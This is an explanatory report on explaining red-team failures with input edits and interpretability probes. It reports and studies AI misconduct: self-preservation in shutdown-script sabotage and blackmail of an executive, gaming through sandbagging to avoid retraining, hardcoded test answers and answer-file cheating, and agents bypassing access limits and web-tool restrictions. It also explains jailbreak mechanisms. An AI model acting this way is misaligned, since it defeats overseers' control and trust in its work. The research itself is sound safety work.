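# Using interpretability to explain red-team failures

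## What it means to explain a red-team failure

Red-teaming means testing an AI model by having people or other AI models try to make it misbehave. A red-team failure is a case they find in which the model does something its developers do not want. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model between its input and its output. To find out why a particular failure occurred, researchers use interpretability along with simpler experiments in which they change the input and watch what the model does.

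The models are mostly large language models, which read text and continue it. Pretraining on a very large body of text gives a model its general abilities, later training teaches it to follow instructions, and safety training teaches it to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Many failures involve no attacker, because models now also work as agents that run commands and use websites, and they may take actions nobody asked for.

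### What red-teaming produces

A red-team exercise produces prompts, transcripts and, where the testers repeat their attempts, success rates by category. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tried 30 jailbreak methods on 32 harmful requests, using GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models that spring. They read each reply and marked it as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. One role-play attack succeeded on 75% of the requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude v1.3. Asking directly, without a jailbreak, succeeded on 3% and 0%, respectively.

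Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts unwanted actions by Claude models acting as agents into four categories: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing a token or fee requirement that restricted access to data, and using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a web-fetching tool.

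Categories like these group failures by the attacker's technique or by what the model did. Failures in the same category can have different causes, and one cause can produce failures in several categories. The link-shortening and the gated data may both come from a general tendency to treat restrictions as obstacles to get around, or they may be unrelated. If they do share that cause, a developer who blocks link-shorteners will have fixed very little. Similarly, a developer who knows only that an attack works on 75% of requests doesn't know why it works, which untried prompts would work for the same reason, or what to change.

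### Input, network and training causes

Suppose a model refuses a request when a user asks plainly but answers it when the user presents it as role-play, as something a fictional character would explain. The question "Why did it answer?" can mean at least three things.

Explaining a failure can mean finding which part of the input caused it. The role-play prompt is longer than the plain one, introduces a character, gives instructions about tone, and makes the request late. An investigator separates these differences with counterfactual edits, changing one part of the prompt at a time. Models pick their words partly at random, so a single reply is weak evidence. The investigator therefore compares behaviour rates, meaning the share of repeated samples in which the failure occurs. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ordinary use. Google's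 Gemma-3-27B, asked to explain some code, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 samples. When the investigators renamed the function's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. Other names that suggest a range also triggered the error, and other neutral names suppressed it, so the cause in the input was the suggestion of a range rather than those two particular words.

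Explaining a failure can also mean identifying what in the network carried the effect. With the role-play request, the model may not represent the request as harmful. Or it may represent the harm as strongly as before, but that representation no longer leads to refusal. The reply looks the same in both cases. A monitor that reads the model's internal representation of harm would catch only the second kind of failure.

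Finally, explaining a failure can mean identifying what in training produced a network like this. Safety training may have included few harmful requests in fictional form, or instruction training may have rewarded staying in character. Karvonen and colleagues recount another investigation, in which a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its fine-tuning data included prompts that had been translated into English and paired with replies still in the original language.

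All three answers can be true of the same failure, but knowing one does not provide the others. The renamed parameters do not show which part of Gemma was misled, or how it came to rely on names over arithmetic. Karvonen and colleagues therefore use "explanation" only for claims about behaviour that can be tested by editing the prompt. Much confusion over whether someone has explained a failure comes from not saying which kind of cause is meant.

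### Reading a network and changing it

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and then processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a list of numbers (often several thousand) that holds what the network has computed about that token so far. Each layer adds to this list. Part of what it adds comes from earlier tokens, so a character introduced in the first line can affect how the model handles a request in the tenth. Another part comes from small units called neurons. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a neuron adds one fixed list of numbers, multiplied by how active the neuron is. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's activation into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats the process.

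Activations are lists of numbers that people can't interpret just by reading them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a model to describe activations in words. Activations can also be pictured geometrically. An activation with 4,000 numbers is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, and a direction is a line through that space. Some directions seem to stand for concepts. If *h* is an activation and *r* is a direction for refusal with length one, the product *h · r* (the two lists multiplied entry by entry and added up) measures how far the activation lies along the refusal direction.

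An investigator can compute *h · r* for the plain request and for the role-play request, and may find it lower for the role-play. This shows that the low value and the harmful answer occur together, but they would also do so if something else in the prompt caused both. To test whether the low value causes the harmful answer, the investigator has to run the role-play prompt again, replace *h* with *h + αr* at some layer, where *α* sets the size of the push, and see whether the refusal returns. A large enough push might make the model refuse even a request for a soup recipe, so a returning refusal does not by itself establish that the role-play worked by lowering *h · r*. It is better evidence if the push only restores *h · r* to its value for the plain request.

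In work published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability researchers took both steps for a related failure, in which a model withholds correct answers. When a statement of harmful intent preceded a multiple-choice question, the model chose a less harmful answer instead of the correct one. The researchers noticed that one internal feature was active when this happened, and that across a broad range of text the same feature was active where the model detected harm and offered an alternative. To test whether the feature caused the withholding, they ran steering experiments, which strengthen or weaken a feature during a run. The stated intent is the proposed input cause, and the feature is the proposed network cause. Neither step shows what in training linked the two.

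### Prediction as the standard

An explanation can sound right but be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that standard interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random, untrained weights. Explanations therefore need a test that does not depend on how convincing they sound. This report uses counterfactual simulatability, by which a good explanation lets someone predict how the model will behave on changed inputs.

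Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, worked the idea out for explanations that models write about their own answers. Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would infer that it will also say yes to penguins. If it says no, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, whatever its merits as zoology. In the formal version, a reader sees an input, the model's output and the explanation, and for each new input either predicts an output or concludes that the explanation implies nothing about it. Chen and colleagues then compute two scores over the inputs for which the reader could make a prediction:

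- precision = the share of those inputs on which the prediction matches what the model actually does
- generality = 1 − the average similarity between pairs of those inputs

The second score is there because precision alone is easy to achieve. The explanation "The model answers this exact prompt" would rarely be wrong, but it wouldn't help anyone find the next failure.

On yes-or-no questions, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached a precision of about 80%, compared with about 50% for coin-flipping. GPT-4, for example, said that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork, but then denied that pork belly would be hard to find. To check the measure, the researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected. Precision dropped from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure does separate bad explanations from better ones. Precision did not correlate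 with how plausible people found an explanation. Both models are old, but the result is still a good reason not to accept an explanation of a failure just because it sounds plausible.

Later work tightened the test by adding a control. A reader may predict well without the explanation, in which case the explanation deserves no credit. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore has the predictor guess twice, once from the original input, the answer and the changed input, and once with the explanation added. For tools that look inside a model, the equivalent control is a transcript-only baseline, in which an investigator sees the text of the failure but has no access to the model's internals.

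The other difficulty is open-ended text. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) points out that nobody can predict the exact wording of a news summary from an explanation of how the model summarizes. The prediction has to be about how often the model does something defined, such as "states the wrong range" or "answers the harmful request". Karvonen and colleagues ask a yes-or-no question about whether a given edit will change the behaviour rate by at least 30 percentage points. They score the claim that it will as true if the measured change is 50 points or more and as false if it is 15 or less.

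In the role-play case, an explanation should predict how the model's behaviour changes when the prompt changes. "The model answers because a character is speaking" predicts that the behaviour rate will stay high if the villain becomes a librarian, and will fall if the user keeps the fictional setting but removes the character. "Role-play confuses the model" predicts almost nothing. Claims about the network or about training should also make predictions, but testing them means changing an activation or a batch of training data instead of the prompt. Retraining a large model to test one claim is expensive, so claims about training tend to rest on weaker evidence.

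One objection to this standard is that predicting behaviour is different from describing the mechanism correctly. Chen and colleagues separate the two, noting that a model's raw weights are a perfectly faithful account of what it does, yet no person could predict anything from them. A rule of thumb can predict behaviour well without describing the mechanism. Karvonen and colleagues also concede that anyone able to run the model could try the edited prompt instead of predicting its result. They answer that explanations are most needed where no clean edit exists, for instance when the question is whether a model suspected it was being tested but did not write that down. If explanations predict well in cases that can be checked, that is some reason to trust them in cases that cannot, though the two kinds of case may differ in important ways.

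### An early attempt: *Jailbroken*

Besides listing attacks in a table, Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons the attacks succeed. Competing objectives arise because developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to be safe. An attack can make these goals conflict, for instance by dictating how the reply must begin, so that a refusal would be an unlikely continuation. Mismatched generalization arises because pretraining covers a much wider range of text than safety training. A model may therefore be able to read a harmful request in an unusual encoding without having learned to refuse it.

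They tested competing objectives with what were in effect counterfactual edits. When they replaced the dictated opening with a neutral greeting, success on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6%. When they inverted a set of instructions that ruled out the usual wording of refusals, it fell from 25% to zero. With 32 requests, these drops are only five and eight cases. The stronger evidence is that the two causes led to new attacks. An attack that combined both succeeded on 94% of the requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude v1.3. On a further 317 requests not used to design it, it succeeded on 93% and 87%. Mismatched generalization also fits a difference between models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, mostly could not understand encoded requests, while GPT-4 could read them and answered about a third.

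Their results on role-play are directly relevant to the running example. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and the role-play attack that succeeded on 75% of requests with GPT-4 never worked on it. But Claude also refused a harmless request in the same role-play prompt, which suggests that it had learned to refuse that kind of prompt rather than harmful content. Claude still answered each of the 32 requests under at least one other attack.

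How far this counts as an explanation is debatable. Wei and colleagues had no access to the models' weights or training data and describe their confirmation as indirect. The two causes are also so broad that either could explain why role-play works, since the instruction to stay in character competes with safety and safety training may have contained little fiction. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two causes a hypothesis and said the reasons for such failures were insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) returned to mismatched generalization, hypothesizing that attack techniques a model resists individually can succeed when combined.

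In *Forbidden Facts*, an early study of a network's internals, Wang, Wang and colleagues examined a model instructed not to give a correct answer. They found that 35 components helped suppress the answer, and that these behaved in different ways rather than dividing neatly into two objectives. "Competing objectives" fairly describes the pressure on such a model, but an engineer can't tell from it which part to change.

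### Why the demand has grown

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to explain fully how neural networks work. On 3 December 2026, the team announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that it now favours research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its main focuses include finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour and monitoring for misalignment that a model does not put into words. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar turn towards practical problems a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

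One of Lindsey's reasons is that there is more to investigate. Models have tried to cover up disallowed actions and have attacked real computer systems, including in the four cases covered by Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Inquiries into such events often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which features of its situation drove the decision. Deliberate testing is also growing. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 the company met its goal of building an automated in-house method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Each jailbreak the method finds is another failure that someone may need to explain.

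Another of Lindsey's reasons concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. This has been the easiest place to look for a motive. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. An investigator with only the transcript therefore has less evidence than a year ago.

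## Reproducing the failure and editing the input

Investigators usually receive a red-team failure as a single transcript. Before asking why the failure happened, they have to measure how often it happens, because a failure that occurs in 2% of samples calls for different experiments from one that occurs in 90%. Measuring this rate and then editing the input require only the ability to run the model, so outsiders can do both on commercial models whose internals they cannot see.

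### Measuring the behaviour rate

Reproducing a failure starts with a definition of the behaviour and a grader that applies it. The grader may be a fixed rule, such as checking whether a file has changed, or another language model with written instructions. Small choices in the definition or grader affect the measured failure rate. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents stop work when an operator tells them to. Agents could choose to terminate, defer or reject, and the scoring rules counted every deferral as non-compliance. In recorded sessions of real software development, 18.5% of the non-compliant responses agreed to stop but picked "defer" as the action. In those cases, there was probably no motive to resist for an investigator to find.

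Next, the investigator runs the same prompt many times with the same settings. To take an invented example, suppose the role-play prompt produces a harmful answer in 24 of 30 samples. The investigator removes the character but keeps the fictional setting, and the count falls to 6 of 30. The observed rates are 80% and 20%, but another 30 samples of each would give slightly different ones. A 95% confidence interval shows which true rates are reasonably compatible with the sample. One standard version, the Wilson interval, runs between the two values of

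(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of samples and *z* is 1.96. For 24 of 30 this gives about 63 to 90%, and for 6 of 30 about 10 to 37%. The intervals are far apart, so the edit almost certainly matters, although the true drop could be anywhere from about 35 to 75 percentage points. If the count had fallen only to 18 of 30, the new interval would have been 42 to 75%, which overlaps the old one. Reliably telling a rate of 80% from one of 60% takes about 80 samples of each version.

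It is easy to read too much into a count of zero failures. A model with a true failure rate of 10% would produce 30 clean samples in a row about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). As a rule of thumb, *n* clean samples rule out only rates above about 3/*n*, so it takes around 300 to show that a failure is rarer than 1%. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week replication project, reported no failures in 100 runs with a standard error of 0.0. The usual formula for the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives zero whenever the observed rate *p* is zero, however few the samples, and the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

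Extra samples also help less when they resemble one another. Biyani and colleagues collected 3,000 responses per model in each of their three settings, but these came from only 50 tasks, each interrupted at ten sampled points with six wordings of the request. If a model is less likely to abandon one task than the others, all 60 responses from that task will lean the same way. They calculated their intervals by resampling whole tasks, because treating the 3,000 responses as independent would understate the uncertainty.

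### Rival hypotheses and single edits

The investigator then lists causes that could each explain the failure and looks for an edit whose effect would depend on which cause is right. *Model Incrimination* (2026) describes two steps: read the chain of thought for hypotheses, then test them by changing the environment. In one of several cases the same group studied in detail, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues (2026, *Why did my model do that?*) asked the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 to improve a fundraising email. Among the company's files was a legal review showing that its main client used the product to surveil an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs, the model added unrequested warnings for investors to the email.

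They first checked that the surveillance was causing the disclosures. When the legal review contained mundane content instead, the disclosure rate dropped to zero. The chains of thought suggested several motives, including ethical objections, legal duty, protecting the investors and protecting the company. If the model were protecting the company, it should disclose less when disclosure would ruin the company, but adding a statement that it would do so lowered the rate only from 65% to 57%. Changing the surveillance to track vehicles rather than people lowered it to 35%, the largest effect of any single edit. Stating that investors faced no risk lowered it to 54%, and deleting a line saying the workflow was automated and rarely checked lowered it to 51%.

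Ethical concern therefore mattered most, but it could not be the whole explanation. When the investigators changed only the recipient, the rate ranged from 88% for the company's board to 11% for its landlords, with a reporter at 29%. A general objection to surveillance would not produce that pattern. The model's account would also have misled them. When required to justify its changes, it cited investor protection in every case and ethics in 84%, although removing the ethical content had nearly three times the effect of removing the risk to investors.

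Singh and colleagues rarely got an edit right the first time, because the model often interpreted it differently than they intended. Karvonen and colleagues automated the editing in a pipeline called CHIVE.

### The dispute over shutdown resistance

The best-known disagreement over a failure of this kind began in May 2025. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI agents, reported that some models interfered with attempts to shut them down. Palisade gave each model a series of easy maths problems. After the third, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer. Some models disabled or rewrote the shutdown script and carried on. OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of 100 runs.

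Palisade also ran a version that instructed the models to allow the shutdown. In the first results, reported in the newsletter Import AI (2025), OpenAI's codex-mini still resisted in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1, while every Claude, Gemini and Grok model complied. These counts are small, but in those runs the models disobeyed a direct instruction.

The sabotage had at least two plausible causes. The models might have had some drive to keep running, or they might have been trying to finish the maths the user had also asked for, without knowing which instruction took priority. Both hypotheses predict sabotage in Palisade's set-up, but their predictions differ when the prompt makes the priority clear, or when shutting down wouldn't interfere with any task.

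Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind tested those predictions in a similar environment in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (July 2025). They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each version of the prompt and counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem, which triggered the shutdown.

| Version | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
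| Original task, no advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to comply with a shutdown message | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, with directions for complying | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown only after the task | 100% |

The warning about replacement matters most for the survival hypothesis, because it should have had an effect if the model valued its own continuation. There were no failures in 1,000 runs, so the true failure rate was probably below 0.3%. The clarified instructions also removed resistance in o3 and o4-mini, with 500 runs each. Gemini's chain of thought fits the same account. After the advance instruction, every run that failed to comply included reasoning about completing the task or saving progress, and 89% also included reasoning about whether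 the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

The third version has a weakness because it both set the priority and told the model to keep asking for problems. Rajamanoharan and Nanda added the second instruction because Gemini sometimes made no call, apparently thinking this was how to accept a shutdown. They counted those runs as failures under their strict definition, so part of the rise from 84% to 100% may come from better directions rather than a clearer priority. The definition also explains why Gemini looked worse here than in Palisade's tests, where only successful sabotage counted.

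Critics had raised the ambiguity objection soon after Palisade's announcement, and Palisade published its reply while the DeepMind post was still in preparation. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) tested four clearer prompts, which reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. Codex-mini prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs even when the prompt said to allow it with the task unfinished. That is far above the original 12%, but comparing the two figures understates the benefit of the clearer wording, because Palisade had also changed the set-up in other ways. The most important change was moving the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. OpenAI trains its models to give those instructions more weight, so the move should have improved compliance, but it made resistance more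 common.

Palisade's most direct evidence for a survival motive came from adding a line that warned the model it would never run again. Resistance rose substantially in every model tested. Gemini complied perfectly under threat of replacement, but the DeepMind prompt had already specified which instruction took priority. A commenter on Palisade's post rewrote the task as a scoring scheme in which a shutdown warning changed what earned points. Resistance fell to 0 or 1 in 100 runs for each model, and adding a similar "never run again" line raised it to no more than 2. The survival language seems to have mattered mainly when the instructions left the priority unclear.

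Palisade later extended the experiment to 13 models in a longer paper. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95% of runs without an instruction to comply. When the user's message included such an instruction, the rate was 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but still 72% for Grok 4. Clarifying that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task lowered Grok 4's rate only to 67%, while saying that shutdown came before any other instruction lowered it to 2%. The results for o3 and GPT-5 support the DeepMind account. Grok 4's behavior is harder to explain by ambiguity alone, because the clarification that should have resolved the ambiguity barely lowered its rate.

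The two teams disagree less than their argument suggested. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* attributes the behaviour to training that makes models "go hard" at tasks, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda allow for a mild preference for survival that their environment is too noisy to measure. The remaining dispute is over whether persistence at a task is reassuring. In the discussion under the DeepMind post, one critic argued that a model which resists shutdown to finish its work is already following the reasoning that safety researchers fear, and that explicit instructions outweigh it only for now. One of the authors replied that a goal the user can set and override is much less dangerous than one the model carries from task to task. The edits cannot settle this, because both accounts predict the same rates.

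Models from 2026 still resist shutdown, though less. On command-line tasks, Biyani and colleagues found that Qwen 3.8 27B failed to stop in 11.7% of tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 8.5% and Kimi K3 in 3.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each failed in at most 1.1%. These agents could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator. Without that protocol, Qwen's rate was 47.5%, and Fable 5's rose from zero to 23%. Doubt about who is asking therefore seems to be an important cause that the 2025 debate largely missed. It is not the only cause, since 61% of non-compliant responses in the recorded development sessions came after the agent had confirmed the signature. In one case, Kimi postponed the shutdown because it had completed its fix but not yet submitted it, which again looks like persistence at the task.

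### Resampling the model's own reasoning

Editing the prompt is a poor way to test whether a reason that appears only in the chain of thought affected what the model did. In a scenario Anthropic researchers devised, a model acting as a company's email agent learns that an executive plans to wipe it at 5 p.m. and that he is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose him, and their reasoning often includes statements about the importance of survival. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) tested whether those statements contributed to the blackmail.

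They took four open-weight reasoning models and collected 20 chains of thought from each that ended in blackmail. For every sentence, they cut the text just before it and had the model continue from there 100 times. They then compared the outcomes that followed the original sentence with those that followed a replacement of different meaning. A judge model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the wipe to explicit blackmail. The importance of a sentence was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of outcomes:

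importance = Σ P(a) log [P(a) / Q(a)]

Here *P(a)* is the share of runs ending in outcome *a* without the sentence, and *Q(a)* is the share with it. The result is zero if the sentence makes no difference.

Deleting a sentence once is often not enough, because the model may write the same idea again later. When Macar and colleagues measured importance with a single deletion, all kinds of sentences looked about equally important. They therefore resampled each time the idea came back and counted how many rounds it took to disappear, which they call its resilience. They then recalculated importance using only runs in which the idea never returned.

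Statements about survival were the easiest to remove and disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their importance, measured as a divergence, was around 0.001 to 0.003. For a behaviour with two outcomes and a rate near 50%, a divergence of 0.002 corresponds to a shift of about three percentage points. Sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues conclude that the survival statements were mostly rationalizations and that the blackmail followed from noticing the leverage and planning to use it.

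This is good evidence about the sentences but weaker evidence about the motive. The emails announcing the wipe stayed in the prompt throughout, so the model could still have been acting to prevent it without writing that survival mattered. The categories also make the motive harder to isolate, because the example given for a planning sentence is a plan to expose the affair unless the executive cancels the wipe, and it is hard to describe the purpose of such a plan without mentioning survival. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and note that what the model computes internally may differ from what it writes.

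Earlier studies edited a model's chain of thought by inserting handwritten sentences, such as an expression of doubt, and measured the effect. Macar and colleagues compared these with sentences of the same kind that the model produced when resampled at that point. Handwritten insertions had almost no effect on the overall rate of blackmail, while some resampled ones eliminated it. Immediately after the insertion, the model continued as if nothing had changed in 25% of handwritten cases and 11% of resampled ones. An investigator who used only handwritten edits might wrongly conclude that the reasoning didn't matter.

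A cause can also act through the chain of thought without being mentioned in it. In another experiment, the researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a wrong answer. They selected 40 chains of thought that reached that answer without mentioning the hint, and transplanted progressively longer portions into a prompt that did not include the hint. The model gave the wrong answer gradually more often as they transplanted more of the reasoning, with no single sentence where the reasoning went wrong. Removing the hint from the prompt would have revealed the cause, which someone reading the transcript would probably have missed.

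The main cost of resampling is computation, since every sentence requires many runs. Anthropic has nevertheless used it on transcripts of real incidents.

### How edits mislead

Almost any edit changes more than the investigator intends. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a coding model that often cheated by writing the answers to its validation tests directly into its program. It stopped when the software around it made it write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The post takes this as evidence of poor judgement rather than deliberate cheating. But the reminder also signals that someone cares about the behaviour, and a model that was cheating deliberately might stop for that reason. After an edit, the chain of thought often reveals such a side effect by referring to something the investigator did not mean to change. Another sign is that a second edit,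 which targets the same cause in a different way, gives a different result.

Singh and colleagues used two such edits on DeepSeek R1. The model had deliberately underperformed on an arithmetic test in 60.5% of runs after reading that a high score would lead to retraining, and its reasoning suggested that it took this as a request to do badly. One edit removed wording that implied such a request, and the other presented the passage as something the user had not meant the model to see. Together they reduced the rate to 4.2%. The same edits reduced o3's rate from 31.6% to zero, but the conclusion is less certain for o3 because the investigators could not read its full reasoning.

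A model may also respond to the artificiality of an unnatural prompt, as Gemini did when it suspected that the shutdown message was a puzzle. The usual check is to compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it does not. In the fundraising case the rates were nearly identical, which is reassuring, but the comparison misses any suspicion the model did not write down. Biyani and colleagues reduced the problem by inserting shutdown requests into recordings of real work. Other models, acting as judges, found these harder to recognize as tests than cases built from benchmarks.

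Some behaviour varies between runs even when the prompt stays the same. Singh and colleagues studied a guessing game in which Kimi K2 Thinking could cheat by reading a file that held the answer. It cheated in 96 of 147 runs that continued from one opening paragraph of reasoning, and in 63 of 167 that continued from another. If a small batch happened to contain more of one opening, the change in the cheating rate could be mistaken for the effect of an edit. Rerunning the unedited prompt alongside every edited version, rather than relying on an old baseline, helps reveal this instability because the unedited prompt's rate will differ between batches. For instance, BlueDot measured 15% resistance in o4-mini over 100 runs, under conditions where Palisade had reported 23.4% over 1,000. Chance could barely account for that gap.

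The grader can change too. A company may update the model that serves as judge, or a human grader may become stricter after reading a few hundred transcripts. The measured behaviour rate then changes even though the model under test is the same. To detect this, the investigator mixes some old transcripts in with the new ones and has the grader grade them all without knowing which are which. If the old transcripts get different verdicts this time, the old and new rates are not comparable.

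An edit may also show no effect because another cause still produces the behavior. In the fundraising case, changing the company's country from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the rate of warnings only from 65% to 59%, which was within sampling error. After the investigators removed several other reasons to warn investors, the same change lowered the rate from 19% to 3%. Testing each cause separately would have led them to dismiss the country. Investigators can find such backup causes only by removing several causes together and then restoring them one at a time, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of causes.

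The opposite mistake is to read too much into an edit that works. Someone who tries enough wordings will probably find one that stops almost any behaviour, so a success found this way is weak evidence about the original cause. The commenter who rewrote Palisade's task advised caution about the results for o4-mini and codex-mini, because those models were used to refine the wording. The result for o3 is better evidence, and so are the results Rajamanoharan and Nanda got when they checked instructions developed on Gemini with o3 and o4-mini.

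### What input edits cannot reveal

Input edits compare a model's behaviour with and without some feature of its situation, so they can't detect a tendency that is present in every situation. If a model had a weak preference for staying on under all prompts, but always ranked it below clear instructions, clarifying the instructions would remove the resistance to shutdown and leave the preference undetected. Palisade Research makes the related complaint that behavioural tests in general mostly prove that a behaviour can occur and reveal less than one would like about when and why.

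A model's suspicion that it is being tested is also hard to isolate when the model doesn't write it down, because making the scene more realistic changes many other things. Codex-mini's resistance might come from being rewarded for finishing tasks, as Palisade believes, but editing the maths problems can't confirm that.

The drop from 80% to 20% in the invented role-play example doesn't show whether the character kept the model from recognizing the harm, or whether the model recognized the harm but the character kept it from refusing.

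## Reading the model's internal state with probes and verbal descriptions

To find out whether a model recognized the harm in a role-play prompt, investigators examine its activations. They use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect one property from activations, or newer tools that describe an activation in words. Unlike input edits, both methods need access to the model's internals.

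### Building a probe

To train a probe, an investigator needs two sets of prompts that differ in one property and match in everything else. For harm, the investigator might pair each harmful request with a harmless one of similar length, topic and phrasing, since otherwise the probe may learn to detect length or topic instead. The investigator then runs every prompt through the model and records the activation at one layer and one token. The token is usually near the end of the prompt, because by then the model has processed the whole request.

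The simplest probe is a difference of means. Its direction is

w = mean activation of harmful prompts − mean activation of harmless prompts

and the score of a new activation *h* is *w · h*. A prompt counts as harmful if its score is higher than that of the point halfway between the two means. A logistic probe instead learns *w* and an offset *b* from the examples, so that

P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

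comes out high for the harmful prompts and low for the harmless ones. It is often more accurate because it adjusts to examples near the boundary, but it can also adjust to accidents of a small data set.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers. The first rises with the harm in the request, and the second rises with the likelihood that the model will refuse. The investigator doesn't know this. The table shows eight invented prompts and their scores from two difference-of-means probes.

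| Prompt | Activation | First probe (threshold 19.5) | Second probe (threshold 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | (4, 3) | 25 | 17 |
| Harmful, refused | (5, 5) | 35 | 22.5 |
| Harmful, refused | (6, 4) | 36 | 25 |
| Harmless, answered | (0, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| Harmless, answered | (1, 0) | 4 | 3.5 |
| Harmless, answered | (2, 2) | 14 | 9 |
| Harmful, answered | (4, 0) | 16 | 14 |
| Harmless, refused | (2, 5) | 23 | 12 |

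The investigator builds the first probe from the top six prompts. The means are (5, 4) and (1, 1), so *w* is (4, 3), and the halfway point (3, 2.5) scores 19.5. The probe classifies all six correctly but misclassifies the bottom two. The model refused every harmful prompt in the training set, so the probe learned a mixture of harm and refusal. It would therefore classify a jailbreak that removes the refusal as harmless. When the investigator includes the bottom two prompts in the training set, *w* becomes (3.5, 1) and the probe classifies all eight correctly.

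High accuracy on the training examples proves little. With activations of 4,000 numbers, a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 prompts perfectly, even if the investigator labeled them by flipping a coin. Accuracy on held-out prompts, which were not used in training, is more informative, but it can still mislead when those prompts resemble the training ones. If the data contain 35 versions of each request, a probe may simply recognize the request. To test for this, the investigator can use a control task, which gives each request a coin-flip label shared by all its versions and trains the same kind of probe on those labels. If that probe reaches 75% on held-out versions, then 75% on the real labels is no evidence that the original probe detects harm. A classifier given only the words of the prompt provides a transcript-only baseline.

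### Recognizing harm and answering anyway

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used the same four groups of prompts, without jailbreaks, to test whether chat models such as Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 distinguish harm from refusal. The researchers located the clusters of activations for refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones. They then checked which cluster the answered harmful requests and the refused harmless ones fell closer to.

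At the last token of the user's request, the harmful requests that the model answered lay closer to the other harmful requests. But at the last of the few tokens that the chat format adds to mark the end of the user's turn, they lay closer to the harmless requests that the model answered. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. The researchers had looked at these positions because removing the formatting tokens made models refuse harmful requests much less often, which suggested that the refusal forms at those tokens.

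Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the last token of the request and a refusal direction from the last token of the whole prompt. In Llama 2, they reported a cosine similarity of about 0.1 between the two, which makes them nearly perpendicular (about 84 degrees apart). On its own, this is weak evidence that the model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, because the directions come from different tokens, whose activations differ in many other ways.

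Better evidence came from a task that reverses the usual link between harm and refusal. The researchers appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model should answer with "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations of a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", which could mean either that the model still judged the request harmless or that the refusal direction produces "No" for any request. Adding the refusal direction on a harmful request also produced "No", although the correct answer was "Certainly". The refusal direction therefore seems to promote words of refusal regardless of how the model judges the request.

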